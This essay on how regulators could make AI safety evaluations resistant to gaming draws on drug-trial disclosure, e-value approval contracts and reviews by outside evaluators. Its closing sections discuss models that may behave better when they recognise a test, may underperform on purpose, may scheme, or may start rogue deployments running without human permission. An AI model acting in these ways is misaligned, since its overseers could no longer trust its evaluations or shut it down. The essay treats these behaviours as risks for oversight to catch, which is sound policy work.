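Reporting of antidepressant trials later improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier analysis with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journal articles matched the FDA's verdict for all 15 positive trials and for 7 of the 15 others, or 47% of the unfavourable trials, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Registration rules and journal policies tightened over the same period, but 15 unfavourable trials are too few to show which of these mattered.

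The antidepressant record is also relevant to the objection that reporting discourages testing. The companies knew that the FDA would see their failures, but they ran the trials anyway, including the 36 that didn't succeed, because the FDA refuses a drug without evidence. Herresthal's model predicts this when the regulator starts out unwilling to approve. Once a drug is on sale, this incentive to test disappears, and companies have been slow to finish the follow-up trials they promised. AI developers in Europe and the United States lack this incentive from the start, because they can release a model without first getting approval, so a reporting duty is more likely to discourage them from testing than it was to discourage companies seeking approval for new drugs.

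Even a complete record of tests can be hard to interpret. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) examined results that sponsors had reported to the US trial registry. Significant results were more common in phase III, the large final trials, than in phase II. Companies tend to drop a drug after a poor phase II trial, and for large companies this almost completely explained the difference. For small companies, part of the excess remained unexplained, and the number of phase III results jumped right at the threshold for significance. An AI regulator would also find it hard to tell whether unusually good final results were suspicious, because a developer that retrains its weakest versions and submits the best one will have such results too.

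### Registries and missing studies

Companies comply slowly when penalties are only a threat, as the American registry shows. The law has required companies to post the results of many trials since 2007, but the government imposed no fines for missing results in the following seven years, according to HEC Paris' *Why pharma firms withhold trial results despite regulation*. *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data* (2026) notes that the FDA can fine a company up to $10,000 a day but rarely does, and that compliance has levelled off.

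Clearer rules helped somewhat. In 2017 an FDA rule widened companies' duty to report trial results and spelled out what they had to report. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues) found that the share of completed phase II trials with results posted within two years rose from 68% to 78%. Most of the rise came from unsuccessful trials, whose share rose from 60% to 75%, compared with 85% to 92% for successful ones. So companies had been holding back failures in particular, and even after the rule, a quarter of unsuccessful trials still had no results posted after two years.

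Drug development also slowed after 2017. The median length of a phase II trial rose from about 700 days to 900. Before the rule, companies followed nearly 70% of phase I trials with another trial within a year, but afterwards they did so for fewer than half. Cancer trials that had run for two years had fewer than four active sites on average, down from about eight.

This looks like the discouragement that the theorists predict, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that companies save money by waiting to read the results their rivals must publish. They found that after the rule, but not before it, companies were less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported. Most of the slowdown figures simply compare trials before and after the rule, so rising costs or other changes in how companies run trials could explain part of the slowdown.

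The danger that developers will wait for their rivals' results is smaller in AI, where a few weeks' delay can lose them customers. It also arises only if results are published, so reporting to a regulator in confidence would remove it.

Companies can also meet a reporting duty while slanting what they report. A study described by Informa Connect found that, once a trial's results were in, drug companies facing intense competition reworded the objectives they had registered. They also supplemented their compulsory disclosures with scientific papers written in a more positive tone.

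Pesticide regulation shows that a legal duty to submit safety studies does not ensure that regulators receive them all. Companies applying for pesticide approval in the European Union must submit the relevant toxicity studies they have carried out. In *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides in the European Union*, Mie and Rudén (2023) searched the European files for 35 studies of harm to the developing brain that companies had given to the US Environmental Protection Agency, and found that nine were missing. They judged that seven of these had affected the European assessment once they came to light, or could have.

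The gap could be found only because a second regulator held the studies. Nine is a minimum, because the count excludes any study that the companies withheld from both regulators. AI regulators could make the same check by comparing what a developer gave to California, the EU's AI Office and CAISI. It would cost very little, and a developer that expected the comparison would find it much riskier to send different evidence to each.

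### What would preregistering AI evaluations take?

A registry of tests makes unravelling possible again, because the regulator can see when a result is missing. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) shows that a compulsory registry of trials can reveal every result even if companies only post results voluntarily, because nobody trusts a company that registers a trial and doesn't post the result. It also finds that this deters companies from running some trials.

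A useful registry entry for an AI evaluation would record, before the test, the details that developers are meant to report afterwards under STREAM, the checklist Reed and colleagues used. The most important detail is which result would change the developer's conclusion. The developer then couldn't quietly move the threshold after seeing the score. Developers should still be able to amend entries, because testers sometimes find broken questions, but the registry would have to keep the old wording and the date of each change.

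Trial runs before registration are the hardest problem. Unlike a drug company, an AI developer can run an evaluation privately in an afternoon, fix or drop whatever went badly, and then register the test and run it again. Felgenhauer warns that preregistration works only if such trial runs are expensive. In AI they cost almost nothing, so the regulator would need a record that starts before registration.

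A rule could require developers to automatically log every run of a listed evaluation on any version of a model, and keep the logs for inspectors. A determined developer could still run the test on a machine outside the logging system. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the state can discover what a company knows through means that private auditors lack, such as subpoenas and testimony under oath. Staff involved in evaluations may also reveal unlogged runs, so whistleblower protection is an important part of any such rule.

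The rule would also need to define what counts as a test. Developers run automated checks throughout training, and every conversation an employee has with a new model is a kind of test. If developers had to report all of it, the regulator would receive more than it could review, and a developer could hide a bad result by including it among a million others. A more practical rule would cover the listed evaluations, plus anything that the people deciding on the release saw or asked for. That second category would give managers a reason to avoid asking, so the original objection would still apply on a smaller scale.

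Security and contamination are easier to deal with. The developer could file the questions and methods with the regulator under seal and publish only that it had registered a test. Reuel and colleagues exclude commitments made before a test from their reporting format and leave them to separate preregistration systems, so somebody would have to build and run one.

Compulsory reporting would not change the developer's incentives. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* argues that preregistration in science makes it harder to hide null results or keep reanalysing data until a result appears, but leaves researchers with the same rewards for a striking finding. An AI developer would likewise still profit from passing a registered test, and would look for any choices the registration left open.

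### A duty to run named tests

Compulsory reporting discourages testing only if developers are free not to test. Polinsky and Shavell argue that if the government could perfectly control what companies find out, it should also make them disclose it, and this would not discourage testing.

Suppose the law in Herresthal's example requires the developer with a standard of 0.5 to test until the deadline and report everything. No unsafe model stays on the market, and the regulator's gain rises to 66 units, compared with 34.6 when the developer had to report but could stop early. But the regulator also withdraws 19 safe models whose tests never produced proof, and the developer's gain falls from 72.4 to 66. In the example with a prior of 0.9, compulsory testing secures the 69 units that otherwise depended on the regulator being suspicious.

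The duty covers only the tests on the list. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not to test them with a heavier rider or to check how long the cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but needn't check whether the smoke is poisonous. Regulators wrote those lists for products they had understood for decades. A list of AI evaluations would go out of date much faster, as models become too capable for the existing tests and acquire abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

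Requiring a particular test also doesn't guarantee that the developer will try hard at it. A law can specify the questions, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use, but it can't easily require testers to be inventive. The best attempt to draw out a dangerous ability may depend on a trick that a tester has only just thought of.

For known dangers, then, a short list of compulsory tests with every run reported would largely answer the objection. It would not cover exploratory work, in which a developer looks for dangers that aren't on any list. A duty to report everything could do real damage there, because the developer can easily decide not to look. Lighter rules make sense for that work. The regulator could inspect a random share of the exploratory records, as in Herresthal's intermediate case, or require a report only when testers find something serious. California's incident-reporting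 rules already make an exception of this kind for deception that a test was designed to provoke. The drawback is that a developer will sometimes call a failed compulsory test exploratory, and the regulator will need the logs to prove otherwise.

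## Can an approval rule make gaming unprofitable?

Requiring developers to report every test doesn't reduce the reward for passing. A regulator could instead demand evidence so strong, relative to that reward, that a developer with a bad product would expect to lose money by applying. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, the statisticians Stephen Bates, Michael Jordan, Michael Sklar and Jake Soloff work out which rules achieve this. Unlike the regulator in the running example, theirs doesn't need a prior probability that the product is good. But it must be able to veto a release, because a developer that can release without permission has no reason to apply.

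### The price of a false pass

Whether an approval test deters companies from submitting drugs they know are useless depends on how much approval is worth. Suppose a clinical trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. A company that knows its drug is useless can still expect to make $40 million by running the trial (0.05 × $1 billion − $10 million). If approval were worth only $100 million, the company would expect to lose $5 million and would not run the trial.

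Call the false-pass rate α, the value of approval *R* and the cost of applying *C*. A bad application doesn't pay if

α × *R* ≤ *C*, or α ≤ *C*/*R*.

If a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the false-pass rate has to be below 1% to make bluffing unprofitable. If testing costs only $1 million, the rate has to be below 0.1%, so cheaper tests need stricter pass marks. In the running example, 30% of unsafe models pass the test, so a single test would deter bluffing only if it cost at least 0.3 units for an approval worth 1 unit.

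Bates and colleagues show that if a rule doesn't deter companies from submitting useless drugs, most of the drugs it approves can be useless. For example, if companies submit 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and 80% of effective drugs pass, then 56% of the drugs approved under the 5% rule are useless.

A much stricter pass mark needn't require much more data. Suppose a trial passes 80% of good drugs and has a false-pass rate of 5%. By the usual formula for normally distributed results, cutting that rate to 1% while still passing 80% of good drugs takes about 1.6 times as many patients, and cutting it to 0.1% takes about 2.5 times as many. This assumes that each patient adds independent evidence.

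Bates and colleagues apply their rule to simplified versions of the FDA's standards, assuming the final trials cost $50 million in total. The table shows what a company could expect to gain by applying with a drug it knew to be useless.

| Evidence required | Chance that a useless drug passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
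| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| Success in one trial, at a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The usual two-trial standard deters bluffing for all but the most profitable drugs. The loosest standard does not deter it for a drug worth $10 billion. The FDA rarely applies a standard that loose, but it did approve the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one of its two trials succeeded and the other did not. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for drugs of doubtful benefit, all of which make bluffing less attractive.

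### Which costs count?

Hossain and colleagues warn that a strict threshold can keep out good drugs. They prove that the best threshold is never below the value at which a company would break even if its drug were exactly as good as the existing treatment. Companies with worse drugs already stay away at that value, so the regulator gains nothing from a lower, stricter threshold.

A drug exactly as good as the existing one has a chance of passing equal to the threshold, however large the trial. The critical value is therefore roughly the cost of the smallest permitted trial, including fixed costs, divided by the revenue. For heart drugs, the median fixed cost of $141 million divided by the median revenue of $3.56 billion gives 0.04, close to the usual threshold of 0.05. Hossain and colleagues put the critical value between 0.1 and 0.2 for a cancer drug with revenue of about $5 billion.

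These thresholds are much looser than Bates and colleagues would accept, mainly because Hossain and colleagues count research and development as part of the cost of applying, while Bates and colleagues count only the final trials. The right measure depends on when the company learns that its product is bad. If it learns this after development, it has already spent the development money, and only the remaining costs can deter it.

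An AI developer learns most of what it knows about a model's dangers after training it. Training may be by far its largest expense, but the developer can't get that money back by not applying for approval. If the remaining tests cost $1 million and the release is worth $10 billion, the false-pass rate has to be below one in 10,000 to make applying with an unsafe model unprofitable.

Hossain and colleagues also argue that a loose threshold does little harm for blockbuster drugs, because a drug's revenue would fall once doctors and patients discovered that it didn't work. This protection is much weaker for AI, because most customers have little reason to care whether a model could help someone else make a weapon.

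The regulator can charge a fee to apply. For a release worth $10 billion and a false-pass rate of 1%, the fee would have to be about $100 million, which would shut out small developers. The regulator could instead take a deposit and return it on approval. The developer of an unsafe model would lose the deposit 99% of the time, so about $101 million would be enough to deter it, while the developer of a safe model would usually get its money back.

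### Developers that aren't sure

Bates and colleagues assume that the developer knows whether its product is good. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, assume that it knows only the probability. The decision to apply then tells the regulator something, because a developer that thought its product almost certainly bad wouldn't pay for the test. From this they derive a limit on the share of approved products that are bad, which is at most about

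α × *R*/*C*.

If an evaluation costs $10 million and approval is worth $1 billion, a false-pass rate of 1% is just low enough to deter a developer that is certain its product is bad, but it gives a limit of 100%, which guarantees nothing. A regulator with the running example's approval standard of 0.8 needs a limit of 20%, and so a false-pass rate of 0.2%, one-fifth as high. For a $1 million evaluation and a $10 billion release, the same standard would require a false-pass rate of about one in 50,000.

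The limit holds only if the developer's own estimate is right, so overconfidence weakens it. Shi and colleagues also cover developers that dislike risk, which are more likely to stay away than the formula implies. They leave out developers that like risk, which may include start-ups gambling with their investors' money.

### Evidence as a bet

A regulator may know little about what a release is worth to the developer. Bates and colleagues therefore consider a more flexible contract, in which the developer pays *C* to run a test and receives a licence to earn up to a limit set by the result. The contract deters bad products if their developers can never expect the licence to be worth more than *C*.

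Such contracts correspond exactly to e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence against a hypothesis, in this case that the product is bad. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. If the licence is worth *C* times an e-value, the developer of a bad product expects to get back at most *C*. Conversely, dividing the licence value in any contract that deters bad products by *C* gives an e-value, because the result is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 for a bad product.

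One can think of an e-value as the payout on a $1 bet against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the expected payout is at most $1, so nobody can expect to profit from the bet. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, note that the term is about five years old, although statisticians have used the idea for much longer.

In the running example, 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones pass the test. Let a pass count as 0.9/0.3 = 3 and a fail as 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. For an unsafe model, the expected value is

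0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 1,

so this is an e-value. For a safe model the expected value is about 2.7. With independent tests, the regulator can multiply the scores. Five passes give 243, and six passes with one fail give 104. A developer that had paid $10 million to apply could then earn up to $1.04 billion after six passes and a fail.

The regulator can let the developer propose any licence of this kind and check only that it meets the definition. Bates and colleagues show that a developer whose product can earn at most *R* will choose an all-or-nothing test with a false-pass rate of *C*/*R*. Self-interest therefore leads the developer to choose the right pass mark, even if the regulator doesn't know *R*.

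They also prove that these are the only contracts that protect a regulator that knows nothing about the mix of applicants. In the worst case, nearly all the applicants have bad products, and any rule that lets them profit does more harm than good. A regulator that had good reason to think most developers were careful could be more lenient.

A contract can also get the developer to reveal what it believes. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) studies contracts in which the developer states in advance how large an effect it expects, with rewards that make honesty its best strategy. An AI regulator could use such a statement to learn how confident the developer was before the test.

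### Stopping at will

A developer can defeat an ordinary 5% test by checking the result after every batch of data and stopping at the first pass. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) design contracts that still deter bad products when developers can do this. They use an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value for a bad product is at most 1 no matter when or why the developer stops. When the developer receives its whole reward at the end, the contract deters bad products if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process.

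The running product of scores in the example is an e-process. By Ville's inequality, an unsafe model's chance of ever reaching an evidence level *a* is at most 1/*a*. If approval is worth 1,000 times the cost of a test, the regulator can therefore make gaming unprofitable by requiring an evidence level of 1,000. With a complete record of tests, a model that never fails reaches that level in seven tests, and a safe model needs about ten on average. When the developer could hide its failures, the regulator had to require more than 300 passes at the same test cost.

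The regulator might also want to allow a limited release early on and widen it as evidence accumulates. The developer keeps whatever it has earned, even if later results are bad. A licence worth *C* times the highest evidence so far would be too generous, because an unsafe model can reach a high level of evidence by chance. Chugg and colleagues instead bound the average value of each reward to the developer of an unsafe model. Such a model reaches level *a* with a probability of at most 1/*a*, so a reward *r* at that level is worth at most *r*/*a* on average. The contract deters unsafe models if these bounds add up to no more than *C*.

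Here is one way to spend a budget of $10 million on a release worth $1 billion in total:

| Stage of release | Extra value to the developer | Evidence required | Cost to the budget | Passes needed with no fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | $50 million | 20 | $2.5 million | 3 |
| Limited public release | $150 million | 60 | $2.5 million | 4 |
| General release | $800 million | 160 | $5 million | 5 |

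Without the early stages, the regulator could allow general release at a level of 100. Early access uses half the budget, which raises the final requirement to 160.

Under this schedule, bad results never reduce what the developer has already earned, so it has no reason to stop testing. But Chugg and colleagues assume that the developer pays once, at the start, and that further tests are free. A regulator would also want to be able to recall a model after bad news. Because recall would only lower the developer's expected reward, the contract would still deter bad products, though it might also discourage some good ones.

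### Checklists and mixed models

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies these contracts to AI. It considers a regulator that sees only a model's outputs and wants to keep every non-compliant developer out of the market without losing any compliant ones. The paper proves that this is possible only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant and a model exactly on the boundary counts as non-compliant. Mathematicians call a set of probability distributions with these properties a credal set.

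A developer can't pass a requirement about a single average by mixing models that fail it. If two models each refuse at most 90% of dangerous requests, no mixture of them can refuse more than 90%. A checklist usually doesn't prevent this kind of gaming. Suppose a model must refuse more than 90% of biological requests and more than 90% of hacking requests. Model A refuses 99% of the biological requests and 85% of the hacking ones, and model B does the reverse. Both fail, but a developer that sends each request to A or B with equal probability refuses 92% of both kinds and passes without having improved either model. The regulator can't simply reject that result, because a single model that refuses 92% of both kinds would produce the same result.

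Singh and colleagues suggest two solutions. The regulator can treat every mixture of failing models as failing, which in this example means requiring an average above 95% across the two topics. It would then also refuse the honest model that scores 92% on both. Or the regulator can use a weighted average, but then a developer can make up for weak safeguards on biology with strong ones on hacking. For catastrophic risks the stricter rule seems better, since refusing some honest developers does less harm than approving a model with a serious weakness.

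The theorem treats the evidence as a single random draw, so the problem is smaller if the regulator sees many independent results. The regulator can then calculate a separate e-value for each topic and use the lower of the two. A developer that fails on either topic can't expect to profit, because the lower e-value is never higher than the one for the topic it fails. An honest developer whose model scores 92% on both topics will eventually build up enough evidence on each to pass. The mixture of A and B will also pass, because it meets the requirement as written. A regulator that objected to the mixture would need to test A and B separately.

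Singh and colleagues tested their contracts on a set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue. The entry fee was 15 and the maximum reward was 250. A model trained to cope with misleading backgrounds earned the maximum, while a model that often relied on them earned less than the fee. In a simulated fairness test, some developers that only just complied stayed out of the market. These experiments show that the contracts can work when the requirement is easy to measure, but neither involved a dangerous ability.

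### Can a regulator state "unsafe" as a hypothesis?

An e-value needs a hypothesis that predicts how often something will happen, such as "the model gives usable help with at least 1% of these weapons requests." Each harmless answer multiplies the evidence against that hypothesis by 1/0.99, so 459 harmless answers in a row bring the e-value to 100. To rule out a rate of one in a million at the same level, the regulator would need about 4.6 million harmless answers in a row. The claim that a model would turn against its developer in some situation nobody has thought of doesn't predict any frequency that a test could check.

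Even with a clear hypothesis, the guarantee depends on how often unsafe models pass the tests. It protects the regulator if a developer stops testing at a convenient moment, but not if the developer runs a weak test. Suppose the regulator scores the tests as if 30% of unsafe models passed, but half-hearted elicitation has raised the true figure to 60%. More than 40% of unsafe models would then eventually reach an evidence level of 1,000, when the contract is supposed to let through at most 0.1%.

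Each test must also provide new evidence, so an unsafe model must have at most a 30% chance of passing the next test whatever the earlier results. If five supposedly independent tests are really the same test run five times, an unsafe model still has a 30% chance of passing them all and scoring 243. Its developer can expect to get back about 73 times its entry cost on average. Many AI evaluations contain groups of similar questions, so a regulator that multiplied the scores for every question would greatly overstate the evidence.

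Test questions also don't usually come from real use. Singh and colleagues assume that the regulator's data are independent samples from the same source. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) uses a result that when tests leave out part of real use, the regulator can't guarantee a regret (its loss compared with the best decision) below half the untested share. If the tests represent 70% of real use, the lowest regret it can guarantee is 0.15, however many questions the developer answers. Sampling live traffic would help with ordinary failures, but a regulator can get live traffic only after some kind of release. Attackers also choose their requests, so past traffic may be of little use in predicting what they will try next.

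### What hidden tests do to the guarantee

The basic rule still works against one kind of hidden testing, in which a developer makes repeated attempts and hides the failures. If every attempt costs *C*, approval is worth *R*, and the false-pass rate is at most *C*/*R*, a developer with a bad product makes no profit on average, however many attempts it makes.

The rule breaks down when a repeat costs less than *C*. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) shows that someone who can choose the best of *N* datasets will find one that passes with probability 1 − (1 − α)^*N*. Suppose a developer pays a $10 million fee once and can then secretly rerun a $10,000 evaluation with a false-pass rate (α) of 1%. After 69 runs, it will have spent about $10.7 million and have a 50% chance of a pass, which would win it an approval worth $1 billion.

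Asking for more data doesn't solve this if the developer can still choose which results to show. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* finds that a reporter can support a false claim even when it must submit half of its datasets. E-values are just as vulnerable. If the developer of an unsafe model runs ten tests from the running example and reports only the passes, the expected evidence is about 110 instead of 1.

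The regulator could charge the fee for every run, but it would need a reliable log of the runs. Or it could base the false-pass rate on the cost of the cheapest repeat relative to the value of approval. If a repeat costs $10,000 and approval is worth $1 billion, the rate would be one in 100,000. Such a test needs about four times as much data as a 5% test, if the data are independent, and the regulator doesn't need to know how many runs there were. A developer could still drop individual answers within a run, so the regulator would need the complete results of the run it was shown.

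The developer must also fix the scoring method in advance. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022) shows that e-values remain valid when the regulator adapts its decision to the data, but only if the e-value was chosen before the data were seen. A developer that tried several scoring rules and kept the one that gave the best score would be selecting evidence again, so these contracts need preregistration too.

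### Can approval come in degrees?

Ramdas and Wang point out that with more than two possible decisions, any rule that reliably limits the risk has to compare an e-value with a series of thresholds. This suits AI fairly well because developers already release some models in stages, as OpenAI did with the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. A regulator could require a certain level of evidence for each stage, as in the budget above.

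But the contracts limit the developer's profit, which regulators don't normally do. The FDA, for example, doesn't cap the profit on a drug. An AI regulator would more likely limit the number of users or the types of customer, and would then have to estimate what each stage was worth to the developer. That estimate could be too low, because even a small release can be worth a lot to a developer that wants to impress investors. If the regulator valued the first stage at $50 million and the real value was $500 million, that stage alone would use $25 million, more than the entire $10 million budget.

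Harm may not grow in proportion to profit. If a model sometimes gives bad medical advice, releasing it to a small number of users limits the harm. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, one malicious user among the first thousand may be enough to cause enormous harm, so the first stage of release needs much stronger evidence than its commercial value suggests. A developer can't publish a model for anyone to download in stages, so the regulator would have to demand all the evidence before publication.

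## Does an outside evaluator solve the problem?

Even with a strict approval rule, the regulator doesn't learn whether the developer tried hard at its own tests. An outside evaluator could run the tests, or at least check them, and the European code and the Illinois law already push developers to bring one in. How much an outside evaluator helps depends on four powers it might have.

An evaluator that chooses the tests stops the developer from picking easy ones. If it can test the model with its safeguards removed, it can make a serious attempt to draw out dangerous abilities. Access to the company's internal records lets it look for results the developer didn't mention. If it can publish without the developer's consent, it can report failures the developer would rather hide, and if its pay doesn't depend on the developer, it can report bad results without losing its income.

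Some of these powers are of little use without the others. An evaluator with good tests and full access would prevent half-hearted elicitation. But if it needed the developer's consent to publish, the developer could quietly commission three evaluations and release only the one its model passed, just as it can with tests it runs itself.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done several kinds of outside evaluation. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. It also assessed four developers together in early 2026 and estimated in November 2026 how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is based almost entirely on public documents. Government institutes such as CAISI run their own tests.

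| Evaluation | Who chose the tests? | Access | Publication | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Mostly Anthropic; METR judged the evidence | Unredacted reports, internal documents, staff | METR published critical verdicts, but not all of Anthropic's answers | Donations |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed | METR, using Anthropic's data | Internal data and about 15 interviews | METR published its conclusions; Anthropic could redact the evidence | Donations |
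| METR's report on four developers | METR | Best internal models, with their raw reasoning | No company could veto the report, but each could redact its own information or leave | Donations |
| Review of Google DeepMind's safety case | The reviewers chose the questions and ran no new tests | Public documents and brief contact | Free to publish | No fee from Google mentioned |
| CAISI's tests | CAISI | Whatever the developer agrees to give | Depends on its agreements | Taxpayers |

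METR accepts no payment from developers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But developers give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they measure use, and METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer could therefore hurt METR by withdrawing them.

### Checking a developer's argument

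The first review in the series was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. It showed METR the unredacted report, a critique by its staff and sample data from its tests, and it answered questions in writing and in interviews. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

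Anthropic also invited METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing passages affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and justified. Readers still can't see the redacted text, but they know that an outsider has seen it and what kind of information it contains. However, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on.

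Anthropic revised its report while METR was reviewing it. METR's draft review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. The corrections improved the report but also hid what it was like when METR received it. METR has since addressed this by publishing separate reviews of the original and revised versions, and it recommends reading the review of the original.

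METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in 2025, and again in March 2026, when it reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. By then it had more doubts about the reasoning. METR thought the model might have behaved better in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests, and it found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic had missed in its assessment. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

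In May 2026 METR decided that another Anthropic report did not adequately support one of its conclusions, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field, supported it.

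The section also relied heavily on Anthropic's unpublished internal tests and monitoring. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, although it had done such a review for the redactions in the sabotage reports.

These reviews are good evidence that METR will criticise a developer it depends on for access. But they came too late to affect a release, and both of the 2026 verdicts drew on what had happened since the model went on sale. A regulator deciding before the release would have had only the developer's conclusion and an expert's opinion that the argument for it was weak. If the regulator ignored that argument, it would be left with its prior, and in the running example it would refuse the model at a prior of 0.6 and approve it at 0.9.

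### Conclusions without the evidence

METR had much deeper access for its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, published on 5 November 2026. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

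METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that METR could respond only by describing its access, saying that Anthropic had made redactions, and saying whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. In a few cases, Anthropic had also refused to give METR relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

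Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would add to the danger METR was worried about. This is a better argument than most appeals to commercial secrecy, but it is only a reason not to publish the evidence. Anthropic could still show a regulator the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it.

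METR published unwelcome conclusions even though Anthropic controlled the evidence. In a separate review the same day, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. The finding came at an awkward time for Anthropic, which was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, according to NDTV.

Without the evidence, an outsider has to trust METR's competence and honesty. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic before, which is some reason to trust it. That record helps less on a question this uncertain, on which METR's own team partly disagreed. Another honest evaluator could reasonably have reached a different conclusion from the same data, and a reader of the redacted report can't tell how different it would have been.

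### A report that developers could leave

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally, and METR ran its own evaluations. METR used this evidence to assess whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

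METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could use in the public report, but had no right to approve the report itself. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments. This arrangement gave METR more independence than some of its earlier contracts, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

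But any company could leave for any reason until it had approved the use of its information, and METR would not have revealed that it had taken part. If a fifth developer had joined, seen a bad private report and left, the public would have read the same report on four developers. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the rule still lets a developer with bad results hide among those that never joined, because outsiders can't tell them apart. Developers that failed tests could hide among untested ones in the same way in the earlier example.

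Each company could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It says companies removed a number of interesting details without any note in the text. When anonymity hides which company had a particular weakness, no company suffers for having it, and the regulator doesn't know where to look.

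METR acknowledges that its relationships with the companies affected its report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but if METR kept flattering claims of the same quality, the report would be biased in the companies' favour. A regulator should put most weight on the overall conclusion, which METR stands by, and very little on the absence of criticism of any one developer.

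### Free to publish, with little to go on

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had the opposite problem. DeepMind had published a structured argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and its tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

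Barrett and colleagues disputed the first step with examples of severe harm that involved no stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital put more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In each case, someone with privileged access made a mistake that the ordinary controls failed to stop. An AI model with similar access might also be able to cause severe harm without hiding anything.

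They also found that the test results were moderately good evidence that Gemini did badly on the particular tasks DeepMind had designed, but weak evidence for the more important claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

DeepMind's safety case lacked information the reviewers needed. It didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the release or had written it only as research. They say that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

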